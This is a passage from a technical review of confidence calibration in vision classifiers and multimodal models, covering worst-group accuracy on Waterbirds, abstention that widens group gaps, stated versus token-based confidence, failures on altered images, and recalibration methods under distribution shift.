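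Sagawa and colleagues did not report confidence, but their accuracy figures still imply a minimum level of overconfidence. With two classes, confidence is the larger of the two probabilities, so it is at least 0.5. In a group with 41.1% accuracy, the signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) must therefore be at least 0.089, even if the network gives both classes a probability of 0.5 on every image.

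The training counts explain why the gap may be much larger, as with the hummingbird feeders. Among training images with a land background, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62.5 to 1, so a model that saw only the background should wrongly label a waterbird on land "landbird" with a confidence of 0.984. Even if the bird's appearance is 10 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird, the odds are still about 6 to 1 for "landbird", which gives the wrong answer a confidence of 0.86.

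Rarity doesn't always have this effect. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use a similar probabilistic argument to separate several kinds of subpopulation shift. A background that is correlated with one class in training raises the model's confidence in that class, but they expect a background that is rare in all classes to lower confidence. On this account, the dangerous groups are rare ones with a misleading cue, like the waterbirds on land.

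### CLIP on the four Waterbirds groups

CLIP can classify these images zero-shot, without seeing the lopsided training set, but it still has weak groups. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, tested two of OpenAI's models. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested a CLIP model that they had trained themselves, along with a modified version called CLIPpy:

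| Model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.4% | 44.9% | 91.6% | 59.0% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 99.3% | 90.2% | 55.6% | 34.0% |
| CLIP, separately trained | 71.7% | 38.8% | 80.2% | 48.1% |
| CLIPpy | 84.1% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 74.9% |

The larger OpenAI model has the lower worst-group accuracy, although the background affects it less. Moving from the usual to the unusual background lowers its accuracy by 9 points on landbirds and 22 on waterbirds, compared with 49 and 33 for the ResNet-50. Its main problem is a bias toward the label "landbird" on either background. With two class names, confidence in the predicted class is at least 0.5, so the model's 34.0% accuracy on waterbirds on land implies a signed gap of at least 0.16.

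CLIPpy starts from an image encoder pretrained without labels and summarises an image by taking the maximum of each feature over all locations. These changes cut the effect of the background to between 2 and 4 points. The last two rows come from a test with three possible answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the first two, and the 0.5 minimum for confidence doesn't apply to them.

A group that is rare in one training set may not be hard for a model trained on other data. Yang, Nushi and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on CelebA did not drop for blond men, so they left the dataset out of their experiments.

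The class names given to a model also greatly affect its error on rare groups. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (November 2026) tested OpenAI's CLIP, a CLIP model trained on LAION data, and SigLIP with two sets of names. One set contained only "waterbird" and "landbird", while the other listed 200 bird species and pooled their scores into those two classes. With each model answering about 90% of the images, the species names cut worst-group error from 51.2% to 6.7% for SigLIP, and from 57.2% and 73.0% to about 30% for the two CLIP models. Much of the apparent failure on rare kinds of image was therefore a failure to connect the bird with an unusual word.

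### Overall ECE is a poor guide to the worst group

Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Their results show what happens to the worst group when a developer relies on the overall ECE. They measured ECE only over each whole test set, so the results don't show how well calibrated the models are on that group.

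One experiment compared 14 criteria for deciding when to stop training, none of which used group labels. Stopping at the lowest overall expected calibration error (ECE) gave a worst-group accuracy 17.9 points below the best achievable on average, the largest shortfall of any criterion. The shortfall was 10.2 points when stopping at the highest overall accuracy and 2.4 points when stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class. ECE may do badly as a criterion because it can be low early in training, when a model's predicted probabilities are cautious and close to the class frequencies.

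They also describe a trade-off in which better worst-group accuracy comes with worse ECE. Their own figures for the two bird and portrait datasets point in opposite directions:

| Training method | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, overall ECE | CelebA, worst-group accuracy | CelebA, overall ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.1% | 12.9% | 62.6% | 3.3% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 9.1% | 89.0% | 8.0% |
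| LISA | 88.7% | 5.4% | 86.5% | 7.7% |
| DFR | 91.0% | 7.1% | 90.4% | 8.9% |

Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high losses, LISA trains on blends of images, and DFR retrains the last layer on balanced groups. All three lower the ECE on Waterbirds and raise it on CelebA. The make-up of the test sets probably explains the difference. The Waterbirds test set contains far more birds on unusual backgrounds than the training set does, so improvements on those groups lower the overall ECE. Blond men are under 1% of CelebA's training images and probably about as rare in its test set, so the overall ECE there mostly reflects how the method affects the other groups.

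### How abstention can widen the gap between groups

A natural safeguard is to let the model abstain when its confidence is low. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested this on three image and two text datasets. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models answered fewer cases, but worst-group accuracy fell on CelebA, and on Waterbirds it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

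In a third image dataset, the task was to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

To explain the results, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin. For a two-class model with confidence p, its size is

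$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and its sign is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. A threshold τ removes every prediction with a margin between −τ and τ. If F is the cumulative distribution of margins in a group, accuracy on the remaining predictions is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

They prove that if the distribution is symmetric about its mean and the logarithm of F is concave up to the mean, the direction depends only on accuracy without abstention. At 50% or above, accuracy never falls as the threshold rises. Below 50%, it never rises. The normal distribution meets both conditions. For example, take margins with a standard deviation of 1, a mean of 1 in the common group and a mean of −0.2 in the rare one:

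| Lowest confidence answered | Common group: share answered | Common group: accuracy | Rare group: share answered | Rare group: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no abstention) | 100% | 84.1% | 100% | 42.1% |
| 0.88 | 52% | 95.6% | 33% | 35.2% |
| 0.98 | 16% | 99.2% | 5% | 27.9% |

In the rare group, the margin distribution peaks on the wrong side of zero, so raising the confidence threshold removes correct answers faster than wrong ones and lowers accuracy. The margins measured on the five datasets roughly had this shape, with disproportionately many confident errors in the worst groups. The theorem doesn't cover Waterbirds, where the worst group's accuracy was above 50% but its margins were skewed towards confident errors.

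The Waterbirds results of Sahoo and colleagues fit the 50% rule for newer models. They ranked images by the difference between the two class scores, which for two classes gives the same order as softmax confidence:

| Model and class names | Overall error, answering about 90% | Overall error, answering about 70% | Worst-group error, answering about 90% | Worst-group error, answering about 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
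| OpenAI CLIP, two names | 27.9% | 24.6% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| LAION CLIP, two names | 37.2% | 34.7% | 73.0% | 78.6% |
| SigLIP, two names | 14.6% | 10.3% | 51.2% | 52.7% |
| OpenAI CLIP, species names | 12.6% | 6.9% | 30.6% | 24.0% |
| LAION CLIP, species names | 10.0% | 5.0% | 30.0% | 21.4% |
| SigLIP, species names | 2.8% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 3.5% |

The overall error falls with abstention in all six rows. The worst-group error also falls in the last three rows, where it starts below 50%, but it rises in the first three, where it starts above 50%. Someone looking only at the overall error would think abstention helped in all six cases.

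Even where the worst group improves, it may improve too little. Jones and colleagues compare each model with a reference that drops the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chooses them at random, regardless of group. To match that reference, the rare group needs many borderline predictions for a low threshold to remove. If both accuracies are above 50%, the density of margins near zero must satisfy

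$$\frac{f_{\text{others}}(0)}{f_{\text{rare}}(0)} \le \frac{\text{error rate of others}}{\text{error rate of rare group}}$$

If the error rate were 40% in the rare group and 5% in the rest, the rare group would need at least eight times the density of borderline predictions. On Waterbirds, OpenAI's CLIP did worse than the reference even with species names. When it answered about 80% of the images, its worst-group error was 28.1%, while the reference would have given 22.7%.

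The problem is less general than the Waterbirds results suggest. On NICO++, a dataset of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six everyday contexts, abstaining on about 30% of the images instead of 10% cut OpenAI CLIP's error in the worst context from 18.0% to 6.6%. Jones and colleagues also found that abstention raised worst-group accuracy on all five datasets after training with group DRO, which makes accuracy similar across groups before any abstention. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example.

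A single threshold causes a related problem when a model returns a set of plausible labels instead of one answer. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, chose thresholds so that the set would contain the right label 90% of the time. In one test on Waterbirds, the set contained the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. That group supplied only 2.5% of the images used to set the threshold, so the average could reach 90% if the set contained the right label for 91% of the others.

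They then set a separate threshold for each group, using features from CLIP, DINOv2 and two other networks. Worst-group coverage varied by up to 35.8 points across training methods under a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points under separate thresholds. With CLIP features and ordinary training, worst-group coverage reached 85.4% on Waterbirds. The method leaves the model's scores unchanged but requires knowing or predicting each image's background. Its guarantee applies to sets of labels, so it doesn't calibrate the confidence in any single label.

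### Income and geography

Some groups, such as poorer households, matter more than birds on the wrong background. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries et al., 2019) tested commercial recognition systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes around the world, with each family's income. Accuracy was about 10 points lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. The same kind of object can look different across homes. Soap, for instance, may be a bar in one home and a pump bottle in another.

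If the poorest homes supplied 5% of a test set, a 10-point accuracy deficit on their images would lower overall accuracy by only half a point. GeoDE, which Ramaswamy and colleagues released in 2023, avoids such an imbalance. People in six world regions took its roughly 62,000 photographs of 40 kinds of object on request. Researchers have mostly used both datasets to compare accuracy, but both record where each image comes from, so anyone with a model's scores could also compute the signed gap for each region or income level.

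### Whether more data fixes the tail

The argument for scale is that larger training sets should contain more examples of rare groups. A kind of photograph that appears 50 times among a million should appear 50,000 times among a billion. Yang, Zhang and colleagues provide some support. They fine-tuned vision transformers of the same size that had been pretrained differently, and measured accuracy on the worst-performing Waterbirds group. It was 51.2% after supervised pretraining on 1.2 million images, 69.9% after 14 million and 82.7% after 3.6 billion Instagram photographs with hashtags. On chest X-rays, which look little like Instagram photographs, the corresponding accuracies were only 40.4%, 47.5% and 48.7%.

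The quantity of training data alone can't be the explanation, however. Starting from CLIP's image encoder gave about 40% on Waterbirds, whether the encoder was trained on 400 million captioned images or 2.3 billion. Both results are lower than the one from training on 1.2 million labelled images.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao et al., 2024) counted how often concepts appear in web data and found that zero-shot accuracy on a concept rises roughly with the logarithm of its frequency in the pretraining data. This suggests that accuracy on rare concepts will continue to lag as datasets grow. If each tenfold increase in frequency adds 10 points, a concept with 1,000 training images is 30 points behind one with a million. Making the whole dataset ten times larger adds 10 points to both, so the gap stays at 30 until accuracy on the common concept nears 100%. To catch up, the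 rare concept would need a thousand times more images of its own.

*The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar et al., 2024) found that CLIP's accuracy was below 10% on more than ten ImageNet classes, such as the night snake, although its average accuracy was between 60% and 80%. Part of the proposed remedy was to replace each class name with its most common synonym in the training captions, such as "ATM" for "cash machine". This helps when a model has seen many examples under another name, but it can do little for things that hardly anyone has photographed.

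Both frequency studies measure accuracy, so they don't show whether confidence is also low on rare concepts. Collecting more images helps less with rare combinations than with rare objects. Ducks and forests are both very common in web photographs, but a new photograph of a duck will usually include water, so a larger collection can strengthen the misleading association between ducks and water.

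## Confidence that multimodal models state in words

General multimodal models, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini, take an image and a question and write an answer. They have no fixed list of classes, so the largest class probability can't serve as their confidence. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands. "Dragonfly", "a dragonfly" and "This is a dragonfly" are different token sequences, so the probability of a single answer is split among them.

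Researchers use three substitutes:

- Token-based confidence comes from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, multiply them, so three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.73. Others take the mean. If the model only has to write the letter of an option, a softmax over the letters gives something close to a classifier's confidence.
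- Agreement-based confidence is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one.
- Stated confidence is a percentage that the model writes when a user asks how sure it is. It needs only one answer and no access to token probabilities, so it works with any model.

A model's token probability, its agreement across repeated attempts and its stated confidence can differ for the same answer. Suppose a user shows a model a picture of a five-legged dog and asks how many legs it has. The model reasons for a few sentences, concludes that there are four, and then gives the token "4" a probability of 0.99. Over ten attempts, it answers "4" six times and "5" four times, an agreement of 0.6. When asked to state its confidence as a percentage, it writes 90%. At a threshold of 0.8, the answer "4" is a confident error by token probability and stated confidence, but not by agreement.

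### What reasoning does to token probabilities

The 0.99 in this example mostly reflects how predictable the answer is once the reasoning has reached it. Welch and colleagues show a real case in which a model gave a length as 3 inches instead of 2, and the probability of that wrong answer rose sharply as the model's reasoning converged on it.

They measured how well each kind of confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than random. The figures below are for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, on naming breeds of cats and dogs and on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images:

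| Task and measure | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeds, token-based | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| Breeds, agreement | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
| MathVista, token-based | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| MathVista, agreement | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Welch and colleagues recommend agreement for models that reason. The MathVista results support this recommendation, but the breed results do not. On the breed task, reasoning halved the value of agreement and lowered accuracy slightly, from about 79% to 77%. Naming breeds is the task most like ImageNet, and the best measure for it was the token probability of a model that answered without reasoning.

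To test the cause, the researchers hid the final answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning. On general questions about photographs, this raised the ranking score of token-based confidence from 0.141 to 0.475. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

### Stated and token-based confidence on the same answers

*Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025) compared all three measures and found that stated confidence was too high and the least reliable, while agreement was often the best. In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a less consistent pattern across seven models. On MMBench, a general multiple-choice test, GPT-4o had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.060 for stated confidence and 0.076 for token-based confidence. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 0.376 and 0.044.

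Qwen's ECE of 0.376 may be the result of missing percentages on many questions rather than poor judgement. When a model left out its percentage, Dang and colleagues entered 50%. Their other results imply that Qwen answered about 88% of the questions correctly, so entering 50% every time would give an ECE of 0.38.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small models on a task closer to image classification: choosing among four dish names for each of 100 food photographs, with and without simulated camera faults. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, although its accuracy fell from 99% to 22% in severe low light. Its mean token probability fell by only 0.06. Neither measure met the confidence condition for graceful degradation, even on a synthetic corruption.

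Under milder faults, token probabilities identified mistakes better than stated confidence did. In strong glare, where the model made 13 errors, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher token probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 91% of the time, compared with 69% for stated confidence. The gap was larger on clean images (92% against 49%), but that comparison is based on a single error.

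### The 2025 study of stated confidence

In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to reason step by step and then state their confidence. Five, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL, were instruct models, which are tuned to follow instructions. Three, including OpenAI's o1, reason in text before answering. The other two, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, also use images in their reasoning. The tests covered university-level questions with images (MMMU-Pro), educational videos (VideoMMMU), facts about pictures (Visual SimpleQA) and visual mathematics (MathVista and MathVision).

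For the instruct and text-reasoning models, ECE exceeded 0.25 in 47 of 56 results. The figures for GPT-4.1 suggest why. If its ECE comes entirely from overconfidence, which fits the calibration curves that Xuan and colleagues plot, then adding ECE to accuracy gives its mean stated confidence:

| Test | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 ECE | GPT-4.1 implied mean confidence | o3 accuracy | o3 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
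| MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 0.321 | 97.1% | 73.7% | 0.047 |
| VideoMMMU, perception | 74.9% | 0.225 | 97.4% | 74.6% | 0.073 |
| VideoMMMU, comprehension | 62.3% | 0.342 | 96.5% | 71.2% | 0.051 |
| VideoMMMU, adaptation | 40.8% | 0.549 | 95.7% | 41.7% | 0.092 |
| MathVista | 47.9% | 0.485 | 96.4% | 50.0% | 0.242 |
| MathVision | 43.0% | 0.535 | 96.5% | 56.0% | 0.111 |

GPT-4.1's mean stated confidence was about 96% or 97% on every test, while its accuracy ranged from 41% to 75%. On MathVision, its mean confidence in wrong answers must have been at least 94%, even if it stated 100% for every right answer.

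o3 behaved differently. Mean confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so o3's was at least 67% on the perception videos and at most 51% on the adaptation videos. It therefore fell by at least 16 points when accuracy fell by 33.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the better results of o3 and o4-mini to reasoning over images. That is hard to establish from two models by one company that hasn't published how it trained them. o4-mini had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.388 on MathVista and 0.327 on MathVision, so reasoning over images doesn't guarantee good calibration.

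### Separating what a model sees from how it reasons

A wrong answer about an image can come from misreading the image or from faulty reasoning about a correct reading. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to state a separate confidence for each, c_v for vision and c_r for reasoning. They combine the two with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

$$c = \frac{2\,c_v\,c_r}{c_v + c_r}$$

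With 0.2 for vision and 1 for reasoning, the result is 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.6.

The training penalises the squared difference between the combined confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It also needs a target for the visual score, but there are no labels for whether the model saw each image correctly. Xiao and colleagues therefore hide 80% of the image at random and measure how much the model's word probabilities change. A large change suggests that the model's description depended on the image. They combine this with a measure of how concentrated the probabilities were.

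Over 13 benchmarks, the smallest trained model had an average ECE of 0.098, compared with 0.167 for the best earlier training method. Splitting the confidence in two without the visual target gave 0.164, so most of the gain came from the target. The untrained model had an average ECE of 0.421, but this comparison is less reliable. On one geometry test, that model had an accuracy of 51.4% and an ECE of 0.773, while overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.486 at that accuracy. A scoring problem may therefore have affected some of the baseline figures.

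A simpler test supports the method. When Xiao and colleagues removed the images from a set of visual mathematics problems, the untrained model's stated confidence still averaged 0.698. The trained model's average fell from 0.834 with the images to 0.218 without them.

They also reviewed 1,000 answers by hand and sorted the wrong ones with a combined confidence above 0.40 into three types. In the largest group, the model misperceived the image, either describing something that wasn't there or getting a visible detail wrong. In the second, its reasoning took a faulty logical shortcut. In the third, prior knowledge overrode the evidence in the image. That threshold is low, so many of these errors would not count as confident at 0.8 or 0.9.

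Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, dispute that such scores assess the model's own reasoning. When they swapped the written description of an image for a different description, the model's confidence hardly changed in about 40% of cases before VL-Calibration training and in 82% to 90% after it. Confidence fell slightly as they hid more of the reasoning, but rose again when they hid all of it. They argue that a model can reach a low ECE by learning how often it is right on each kind of question.

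This objection applies more strongly to the split into two scores than to the combined confidence. With its reasoning hidden, a model can still use the image and the question, and removing the image sharply lowered the trained model's confidence. But if the visual score barely changes when the description changes, it is weak evidence about whether a particular error began with misperception.

### When memory overrides the image

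Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested the third group of errors in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals, then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs. The models averaged 2.12% accuracy. Across seven kinds of image, including altered logos, flags and game boards, they averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched what prior knowledge or the surrounding pattern would suggest. All five models scored 100% on unaltered images of the familiar subjects.

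The image encoders capture the extra leg. A simple classifier trained on features from such encoders distinguished the leg counts with 95.26% accuracy, so the information seems to be lost when the language model writes the answer. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%. As with the hummingbird feeders, familiar surroundings seem to make the usual answer more likely.

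Newer models still have this problem. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested 16 models on 554 pairs of normal and altered images, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four:

| Viewer | Normal images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The open model Gemma 4 31B had the best result on altered images, at 64.6%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored below the best open models. In about 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual count. They did this more often when a part was missing than when the image had an extra one.

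These scores don't measure how much models have improved since 2025. CounterCount offers four options per question and includes easier subjects, such as houses, where accuracy was 82%, compared with 20% on insects and other bugs. Alzahrani and colleagues also switched off reasoning in the main test. Turning it on in four open models raised accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 points, and warning models that counts might be unrealistic added 4.3 points.

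Both studies measure accuracy and how often models give the usual answer, not confidence. Vo and colleagues call the models overconfident because of how they behave. For example, o4-mini could crop and enlarge images but did so on only 29.66% of questions. Repeating each experiment five times changed average accuracy by less than a point, which suggests that the models mostly repeat the same wrong answers, so checking whether repeated answers agree may not expose these errors either.

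### Hard photographs and the limits of comparison

Multimodal models can also act as ordinary classifiers if the prompt lists the class names. *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification* (2025) reports that GPT-4V reached 60.6% accuracy on ImageNet with all 1,000 names in the prompt, compared with 74.8% for a large CLIP model. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

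For *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout the same list and told them to guess if unsure and never to mention uncertainty. This setup makes the models' accuracy comparable with a classifier's but prevents them from stating how confident they are.

Evidence of how newer models perform on the hard photographs in ImageNet-A is indirect. Judging by the answers it shared with SigLIP 2 in Volkov and colleagues' search for wrong labels, GPT-5.4 matched the official label on at least 40% of the set, but its accuracy could be much higher. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) tests newer models on tasks chosen to expose their weaknesses. Across three broad groups of tasks, GPT-5.5 scored between 56% and 85%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 66% and 84%. These scores combine different skills, so they cannot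 replace a test on hard photographs.

In the tests with dishes, breeds and ImageNet classes, the model has to name an object, as in the classifier tests. Counting an animal's legs is only partly comparable. A familiar cue conflicts with the visible evidence, but the model may recognise the animal and still give the wrong number. MathVision and MMMU-Pro mostly test what a model does after recognising the contents of an image, so GPT-4.1's ECE of 0.535 on MathVision isn't comparable with CLIP's 0.083 on ImageNet-A.

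Xuan and colleagues isolated the effect of the image by giving models the same mathematical problems as pictures and as text. GPT-4.1's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.111 with pictures and 0.007 with text. For the larger Qwen2.5-VL, it was 0.353 with pictures and 0.008 with text. Most of the calibration error on the pictured problems therefore came from having to read them from an image.

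## Recalibration, fine-tuning and abstention under hard shifts

A developer whose classifier is overconfident on hard images can correct its confidence scores after training or change how it is trained. If neither works well enough, the model can still abstain on doubtful images, which can work with less accurate confidence scores. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but more often on drawings, corrupted images and images from new hospitals than on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet.

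### What one temperature can and cannot do

Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, because dividing every logit by the same positive number T leaves the largest logit largest. It changes only the confidence, which for the top class is

$$p_{\text{top}}(T) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}} - z_j)/T}}$$

None of the differences in the exponents is negative, so changing T moves the model's confidence in the same direction on every image. It therefore cannot make the model less confident on one set of photographs and more confident on another.

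Suppose a model has a mean confidence of 0.80 on two test sets of equal size, with an accuracy of 0.90 on one and 0.60 on the other. Its signed gaps (confidence minus accuracy) are −0.10 and 0.20. A temperature that lowers mean confidence to 0.75 on both sets changes the gaps to −0.15 and 0.15. The gap over the pooled images is then zero, even though mean confidence differs from accuracy by 0.15 on each set.

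Prompt-tuned CLIP tends to be underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new ones. For one tuning method, MaPLe, *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* reports that temperature scaling lowered average ECE on the tuning classes from 3.19% to 2.89% but raised it on new classes from 5.76% to 7.28%. These changes may not be due to scaling alone. Accuracy also differs slightly between the scaled and unscaled results, which temperature scaling can't cause, so the figures probably come from separate training runs. With two other tuning methods, ECE either rose on both groups of classes or fell on both.

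### Calibrators that adapt to the test set

One way around this limit is to choose a different correction for each test set. Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, observe that the best correction depends on how many answers in the calibration set are wrong. Their method, ACE, therefore fits two corrections, one on 25,000 ordinary ImageNet images and the other on a hard set drawn from the same images. Much as in adversarial filtering, the hard set keeps all the model's errors but only a tenth as many correct answers, so accuracy on it is about 9%.

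For a new test set, ACE blends the two sets of corrected logits. The weight on the ordinary correction is

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{mean confidence on the test set}}{\text{mean confidence on the ordinary calibration set}}$$

If mean confidence is 0.8 on ordinary images and 0.6 on the new ones, α is 0.75 and the hard correction has a weight of 0.25. With temperature scaling, the blend is equivalent to a single intermediate temperature for the whole test set. ACE needs labels only for the ordinary images, but it also needs a batch of unlabelled test images to compute α.

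Zou and colleagues tested ACE on ImageNet-A with three networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The figures below are ECEs for a flexible correction called a spline, which maps confidence to accuracy with a smooth curve. The last column shows a rival approach, which fits the spline on calibration images with added noise:

| Network | Spline, ordinary images | Spline with ACE | Spline, noisy images |
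|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.454 | 0.311 | 0.324 |
| ViT-Small | 0.380 | 0.235 | 0.225 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.279 |

ACE helped all three networks and hardly changed ResNet-152's ECE on ordinary images, whereas fitting on noisy images made its ECE on those ordinary images worse. But the errors remain large. Plain temperature scaling reduced ResNet-152's ECE from 0.509 to 0.426, and adding ACE reduced it only to 0.381. Much of ResNet-152's error comes from how the images were selected, because it is a close relative of the network used to filter ImageNet-A.

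ACE's weak point is how it sets the blending weight α. It estimates a test set's difficulty from the drop in the model's confidence, so a model that stays confident while getting answers wrong receives almost the ordinary correction. Zou and colleagues found that their formula for α was nearly optimal on ImageNetV2 but worse on ImageNet-A and on drawings. ACE also applies the same blend to every image in a batch, so it can't correct both overconfidence and underconfidence within one test set.

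Li and colleagues combine CLIP with an ordinary classifier to estimate accuracy without labels. They fit CLIP's temperature on the unlabelled test images, choosing the value that brings its probabilities closest to the ordinary classifier's. This requires a second classifier trained for the task, and it copies that classifier's confidence, including any overconfidence. On Entity30, a benchmark that tests broad categories on subtypes missing from training, CLIP's ECE fell from 0.474 to 0.321, which is still very high. The baseline was also weak because it used CLIP's similarities without the usual multiplier of 100. Simply fixing the temperature at 0.01, which is equivalent to that multiplier, gave a lower ECE in several cases.

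### Carrying a temperature to new images and labels

Image-text models may need simpler corrections. Tu, Deng and colleagues tested 35 of them, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP and BLIP, in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* (2024). They fitted one temperature per model on one dataset and used it on another with different images and class names. A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, clearly lowered ECE on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Temperatures also carried over between broad labels such as "bag" and narrow ones such as "backpack", though matching labels worked somewhat better.

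The fit needs very little data. ECE stopped improving after about 40 to 50 labelled images, even on ImageNet, where that many images leave most of the 1,000 classes without an example. This is plausible because the method estimates a single number. A zero-shot model also applies the same learned multiplier to every list of classes, so if the multiplier is too large for one task, it will probably be too large for others.

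Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of these models to about 0.05 but raised that of classifiers trained on ImageNet to about 0.15. We would expect this rise if many of those classifiers were underconfident on ordinary images. Such underconfidence is also the most likely explanation for the conflicting results on ImageNet-A.

Tu and colleagues used no real images for calibration. They used GPT-3 to write descriptions of each class and the image generator Stable Diffusion to generate one image per class from them. Average ECE across four groups of ImageNet-Sketch classes fell from 0.17 to 0.07, but it was still 0.12 on one group, made up of living things.

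Most of this evidence comes from drawings, renditions and re-collected photographs. (The study's ImageNet-V2-A test set is a version of ImageNetV2, not ImageNet-A.) Visual distance between the calibration and test images only weakly predicted the remaining error, so fitting a temperature on photographs that look like the test images is not necessarily safe.

### The 2025 comparison and the case for ensembles

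The widest test of these repairs on realistic shifts is by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks and combined five training methods with ten corrections applied after training. The shifts included new subtypes of animals and objects, wildlife cameras in new places, different medical scanners, and a move from photographs to other kinds of picture. They did not test ImageNet-A or ObjectNet, or select images on which models fail.

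Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, were better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch, whichever correction was applied afterward. In a separate test, this advantage came from pretraining rather than model size. The result is consistent with fine-tuning harming CLIP's calibration, because the comparison was with networks trained from scratch and did not include zero-shot CLIP.

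The most reliable correction for a single model was temperature scaling with texture photographs. Roschewitz and colleagues added these photographs, which were unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images used to fit the temperature. About one texture image for every ten ordinary ones worked well. None of the available classes is right for a texture, so these images presumably push the fitted temperature up. The method did at least as well as a more complex one designed for shifted images, but it often made calibration on ordinary images worse.

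Changing the training had a similar drawback. For models trained from scratch, combining label smoothing with a reward for spread-out probabilities gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks before any correction. After correction, no training method was consistently better than the standard one. This resembles the pattern in ConvNeXt, which is underconfident on ordinary images, so its confidence can fall more slowly than its accuracy on harder images before it becomes overconfident.

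They also tested a correction that, like TrustMix, adjusts each image's temperature according to how far its features lie from familiar ones. It helped considerably on mammograms, worsened calibration in some tests on tissue slides, and had little effect on several other tasks, including both subtype benchmarks. This supports the suspicion that the features of a rare kind of object may not lie far from familiar ones.

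Ensembles lowered calibration error under shift with every correction method. Each combined three models, and averaging their predictions lowers confidence where they disagree. If all three give "cheetah" a probability of 0.9, the ensemble's confidence in "cheetah" is also 0.9, but it falls to at most 0.63 if one of them gives "jaguar" 0.9 instead.

Fitting temperatures to the ensemble members before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while fitting one temperature to the finished ensemble was often better on ordinary images. A likely reason is that averaging makes the ensemble slightly underconfident on ordinary images, which helps under shift, and fitting a temperature afterwards removes that underconfidence. Adding texture images often made ensembles worse. Ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained models gave the best results overall.

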